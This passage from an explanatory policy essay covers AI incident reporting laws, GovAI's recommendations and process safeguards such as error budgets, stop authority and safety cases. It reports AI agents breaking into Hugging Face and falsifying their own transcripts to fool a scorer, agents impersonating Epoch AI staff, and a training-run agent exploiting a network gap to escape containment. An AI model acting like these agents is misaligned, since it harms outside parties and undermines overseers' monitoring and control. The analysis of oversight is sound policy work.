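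Congress has been a weak substitute so far. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in, with a deadline of 1 October. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify the day before. The senators heard from witnesses including METR's president, who could tell them a great deal about the agents. But his or her colleagues at METR had not been allowed to examine OpenAI's response.

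State inquiries are slow, and a company may have replaced a model several times in the 20 months an inquiry can take. But the NTSB published a preliminary report about two months after Herzberg's death, giving the basic facts without a conclusion about the cause. A state investigator of AI failures could do the same. The company would report first, because it knows the most at the beginning, and the state body would use its powers to investigate questions the company has reason to leave out.

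### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

Two small organisations published reviews of the same events on 13 November 2026. In October, AI agents that the testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating had probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

No regulator had required either report. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, noted that Trajectory nevertheless disclosed that it had a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. This is an ordinary organisational cause, with no deadline involved. Like the pharmacy company whose only trained tester had left, Trajectory seems to have had no adequate cover for one person. Epoch proposed that firms testing AI should, at minimum, get consent from anyone a test might affect,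 monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

Neely thinks each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, and it would also explain why the method is hard to use elsewhere. A company whose agents damaged only its own systems has no second organisation to publish its own account, and many victims would not know whose agents had attacked them.

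### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. They have 15 days from discovering one to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
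- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The first three categories plainly did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. The fourth is closer, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and the evaluation was a test of hacking, not deception. But in the reasoning the researchers read, the agents were trying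 to fool the automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. The state would also have had to show a higher risk of catastrophe.

Whitford's *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (2026) identified a general problem for American lawmakers, who had no clear way to deal with serious testing incidents that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. In September, three state legislators, including the sponsors of California's and New York's laws, called for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

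New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Its definition of an incident largely follows California's, so the shorter deadline would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in either. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Because auditors do not have to wait for an incident, they could notice before anybody was harmed that a company had stopped running a test.

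The European Union's threshold is lower. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets the time limits for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with one another.

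There was still no federal equivalent in early December. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) described an outline for a SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican had introduced in November. The act would require companies to publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. Other Republicans wanted agencies to use existing laws first. The main federal law against hacking fits these cases poorly because prosecutors must prove that someone intended to gain unauthorised access, and in many of these cases nobody had told the agents to break in.

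### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, made seven recommendations for closing these gaps:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is running it.
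5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have mattered most in May 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A duty to report would have forced someone to write down what they had seen and decide who was responsible for it, whatever the regulator then did. The fourth addresses the week when Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but OpenAI did not know the intruder was its own. The seventh goes further than the NTSB's recommendations, which are not binding.

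The third and fifth could reveal production pressure, depending on their details. If "data" means only transcripts and model versions, a developer could comply fully and still delete messages about the launch date. Lawmakers would need to add release plans, waivers and requests for staff to the definition.

### Liability, secrecy, candour and cost

Companies have good reason to fear that a frank post-mortem will be used against them in court. Liu reported that on 29 September an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face break-in, seeking an injunction, not damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". Hawley also planned a bill to make developers liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

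US law partly addresses this problem in aviation by barring NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, though victims can still sue and establish the facts in other ways. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the September hearing, suggested that senators consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness. That might make companies more candid about their mistakes, because they would owe damages whether or not they had been careless.

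Companies have the strongest case for secrecy about technical details. A description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, so a company should be able to withhold it until engineers have fixed the flaw. Keeping training methods from competitors is a weaker but valid reason. Neither reason justifies withholding most of what an organisational review needs to publish: when staff first noticed the problem, who could have stopped the work, which safeguards were off, and what reasons managers gave. OpenAI could have explained why its on-call staff let the evaluation run on 27 June without disclosing any hacking methods. A regulator can receive the full report in confidence and publish the parts that aren't sensitive, and SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public-records law.

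Employees can be less open with investigators when the findings will be published, which is why blameless reviews leave out names. They may hold back even more when the company controls both the inquiry and their jobs. Investigators could promise witnesses confidentiality and identify people in the published findings only by role.

Small firms have less to spend on reviews. The $400,000 of computing that METR and Redwood used is negligible for OpenAI but could exceed a start-up's whole safety budget. Much of that cost came from the number of agents, however, and a firm running 50 would have far less to read. New York's threshold of $500 million in revenue exempts smaller developers. But Trajectory is small, and its agents still attacked someone else's website. A rule that applied only to large developers would not have required Trajectory to report. It makes more sense to ask every firm for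 a short report and reserve expensive investigations for serious cases.

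## Which changes of process hold when the next deadline comes?

Organisations usually adopt new safeguards soon after a failure, when everyone remembers the harm and no launch is imminent. A year later, the people who handled the incident may have left, and the safeguard may be the only thing delaying a finished product. Post-mortems tend to recommend the same few remedies, and each can fail at that point in a different way.

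### The error budget

Operators of online services have a rule for this situation called the error budget, which Google's engineers popularised. The developers and the people who keep the service running agree in advance how much downtime to allow. A target of 99.9% uptime over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes. Developers may release new versions until they have used up those minutes, and after that they may release only repairs.

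Suppose one faulty release takes a service down for 25 minutes on day 6, and another does so for 12 minutes on day 14. The team has 6.2 minutes of its downtime budget left. An eight-minute outage on day 20 exceeds that, so releases stop. They resume on day 36, when the first outage drops out of the 30-day window and the total falls to 20 minutes.

The rule is hard to dispute when a deadline comes because software counts the minutes and both sides accepted the target before they knew who would want an exception. It also gives developers a reason to test, since a careless release uses up minutes they need for the next one. But an executive can grant an exception or relax the target. Lowering the target from 99.9% to 99.5% raises the budget fivefold, to 216 minutes.

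Error budgets suit outages because outages are common enough to count and users mostly recover from them. But if one release in 100 causes a death, a team that releases monthly has an 89% chance of getting through a year without one. The budget would be untouched all year, and the rule would allow every release until someone died. A team also shouldn't treat any number of deaths as a budget it is free to use up.

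An AI developer could instead set a budget for something more frequent, such as waived tests. A team might be allowed two waivers a quarter, and a third would stop all releases until the team had run the missing tests. Release software would have to count the waivers, because a limit on self-reported incidents would encourage staff to report fewer. There is no published record of an AI developer trying this, so its value is a guess.

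### Tests that can block a launch

A test can block a launch under pressure only if someone writes down the test, the pass mark and the consequence of failure before seeing the result. Otherwise the team can adjust the criteria, as Feynman saw NASA do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which AI companies halt development or deployment if their safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability must have them during development too, whatever the company's plans for it.

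The upper level, which OpenAI had set in advance, changed how the company treated a valuable product, a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and began monitoring all its use with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level.

By then, however, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to update it, since dangers that were theoretical in 2023 had become real. But a company that revises its thresholds just as its models reach them could also loosen them, and outsiders can check for this only by comparing the versions.

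In September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. It had promised to let behaviour problems block a launch after an update made GPT-4o flatter users, and it kept that promise the day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Outsiders cannot tell from Jain's phrase where the bar was, or whether OpenAI had set it before the tests.

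### Who can stop the work

The authority to stop a release is most reliable when the person who has it is not responsible for the launch date. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks this authority because the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, but a board committee can halt a release. According to a 2025 comparison, *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind has internal councils that approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Such a council may join after others have worked out how to go ahead.

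On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand until two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

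OpenAI's month-old rule allowed 30 minutes for stopping, but stopping took about five times that long. Detection was much faster than in the spring, when agents had misused the network for weeks, so the delay now came between the alert and the stop. Staff may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, but that is speculation.

A company can find such delays without waiting for an incident by raising a realistic false alarm at an inconvenient time, such as the week before a launch, and measuring how long the work takes to stop. A drill also lets staff practice stopping expensive work without being blamed, which matters if fear is why nobody uses their authority to stop it.

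### Reserved time and money

A company can protect testing by fixing its length instead of its end date. Suppose a model is due on 18 May, tests take 14 days, and the launch is on 1 June. If the model arrives a week late and the launch date doesn't change, testers have seven days left. If the 14 days are fixed, the launch moves to 8 June, so the delay affects the schedule of the people who caused it.

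Reserving days for testing fails when developers keep changing the model during those days, because testers then examine a version that nobody will release. The schedule needs a date after which any substantial change restarts the testing period. Research on ordinary software supports reserving the time, since people under time pressure tend to cut checking first, but no published study compares AI teams with and without reserved testing time.

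The budget for monitoring needs similar protection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. With a fixed number of chips, ten days of work would take twelve. A manager who is two days late can therefore see that cutting the monitoring would recover the time. Budgeting for monitoring as a share of all computing is safer than setting a fixed sum, because a share grows with the number of runs.

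OpenAI's priorities in August are mildly encouraging. It had paused much of its research until it could move the work to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first. But that was a month after the break-in, and a budget round in a year without incidents would be a harder test of those priorities.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access only if nothing goes wrong. If a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000, releasing the model to 100 million people at once would harm 10,000 of them. Starting with 1% would harm about 100, probably enough for the developer to notice. But if the fault harms one user in ten million, there is a 90% chance that nobody in the first million is harmed.

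The first stage also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update partly because the small number of users who tried it first liked it. Under a deadline, a company can also shorten each stage to a few days and still say it released the model gradually.

Since the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any release, OpenAI has divided a model's development into research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes reported that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese report on the policy, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. Once employees use the model, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so safety depends more on how the model itself behaves. Staff review the alerts from employee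 use again before public release.

According to the same account, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, but "may" allows a busy company to proceed without that review. A firmer rule would specify how long each stage lasts and who must agree to end it.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies write safety cases and that governments encourage companies to share them. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If Thiokol's managers had needed one for *Challenger*, they would have had to provide evidence that the seals worked at 26 °F, and they had none.

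OpenAI's September proposal applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable model brings new complications.

The training run of 20 September already had a safety case of some kind. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted by IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The case also assumed, correctly, that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. Because OpenAI had written both assumptions down, it could tell immediately that the first was false, but writing them down had not led anyone to find the gap before the agent did.

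In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Under a deadline, a safety case can become paperwork to finish, so it needs a reviewer who has time to challenge its assumptions and nothing to lose by rejecting it.

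### Recommendations that close too early

Tracking means giving every recommendation an owner and a date, and keeping it open until someone has done the work. But tracking can also fail. The Presidential Commission found that one of NASA's tracking systems had listed the O-ring problem as closed five days before *Challenger*'s last launch, although nobody had repaired the joint.

An action item should therefore be closed only after a demonstration that the change works, judged by someone other than the item's owner. Uber did part of this when it ran its revised software through a simulation of the fatal crash. A measured result, such as "staff stopped a run within 30 minutes in the last three drills", is stronger proof than a written policy that "staff can stop a run", which is easy to mark as done without evidence.

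Outside assessors who return regularly may help process changes last. OpenAI's terms for the four groups it invited in November cover disputes, conversations with employees and publication. An assessor could use that access to check whether the company has kept old promises, as well as to assess new models. A change of ownership can also put planned safeguards at risk. Uber sold its self-driving unit about three years before it expected to finish the safety system that the NTSB had recommended.

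### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. The second pause, which OpenAI dates from 20 September to 1 October, covered training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. However, OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run and announced the wider pause several days later. It also decided to start a new run rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

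In August the company wrote of "great cost and delays", and in November it said that stronger evidence requirements slow its releases. The pauses are evidence that a leading developer can sometimes stop while its rivals continue.

The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI's process will hold. Both followed incidents, so neither shows that the company would stop because of a warning alone. The August changes also left open the gap that an agent found in September. OpenAI was under pressure to be careful as well as fast. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that lawmakers and experts wanted AI companies to slow down, and that OpenAI's agents had just embarrassed it on federal websites. In those weeks, another incident might have harmed the company more than a delay.

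Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence because OpenAI acted before release. But the company launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was fairly short. A harder test would be a long delay, in a quiet period, while a rival launched something better.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

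The argument is reasonable, but every developer can make it about the others. By the test Barkett and colleagues proposed for policy changes, this one looks more like drift than learning, because Anthropic was responding to its competitors and loosened its policy. In the company's favour, it made the change openly, and an honest policy is better than a promise that managers expect to break.

In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which more than 1,000 people signed. Earlier in the year, Mowshowitz had agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with that model's release, but wrote that Anthropic's process for such decisions "is breaking down" and might not reach the right answer for a later model.

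When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report only partly supports this. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

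If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, each more capable model weakens that protection even if no one skips a test. A year without a catastrophe would then be poor evidence that the process works.

### Why one company's process is not enough

An internal rule can change who makes a decision without changing what the company loses by waiting. Suppose two developers compete for $100 million in profit. They split it equally if they release together; otherwise, the first to release gets $70 million and the other gets $30 million. Extra testing costs a developer $5 million. Every hurried release costs each developer $8 million through accidents, lost trust and stricter rules. The table gives one developer's result in millions of dollars.

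| | Rival tests for longer | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| This developer tests for longer | 45 | 17 |
| This developer releases at once | 62 | 34 |

Releasing at once earns a developer $17 million more than testing first, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore release at once and earn $34 million each, although they would have earned $45 million each if both had tested. Stop authority, reserved time and a good safety case don't change these figures. They help a company that is determined to wait, but it still earns $17 million less than it would by releasing at once.

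A penalty of more than $17 million for releasing without the tests would make waiting the better choice for both companies, if someone outside them could detect violations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts outside oversight in principle, and calls for collective action by developers together with government measures that "shift incentives". A manager facing a deadline cannot waive a court order. California sought one requiring safeguards in November, when it sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped test environments, according to EconoTimes.

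The federal government was less willing to help. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and he meant to keep it there, Condon reported. Developers that coordinate without government involvement also risk accusations of collusion. Altman's support for a slowdown had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

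### Shared limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text during pre-training (lower is better). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity, the logarithm of this score, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

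OpenAI also published its own scores, although this gave competitors, in Pachocki's words, "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 30 November its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman broadened the idea. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

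One objection is that scores per token aren't comparable across models. Models read text in pieces called tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their score per token is lower. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total error of 900. One splits the text into 1,300 tokens, for an error of 0.69 per token, while the other splits it into 1,800, for an error of 0.50. A limit of 0.68 would stop the second model but not the first. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would solve this if everyone used the same text.

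Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using pre-training scores as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary, gives the details:

- The score misses what models learn later, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training score than its o3 model, but o3 did better on Anthropic's index of overall ability, by 149 to 137. The limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
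- Developers could change their training methods to get a worse score without making the model any less capable, at almost no cost.
- A limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training tasks contributed to recent incidents.

The second drawback is that developers across the industry could change the criteria to meet a schedule, as individual teams are known to do. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, but they give developers more to argue about when a result is close.

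*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have left open where the first limit should be and how a developer would show that it was ready to pass it. Developers would have to agree on both before any of them had a model close to the limit, because after that any proposed number would help one company's schedule and hurt another's.
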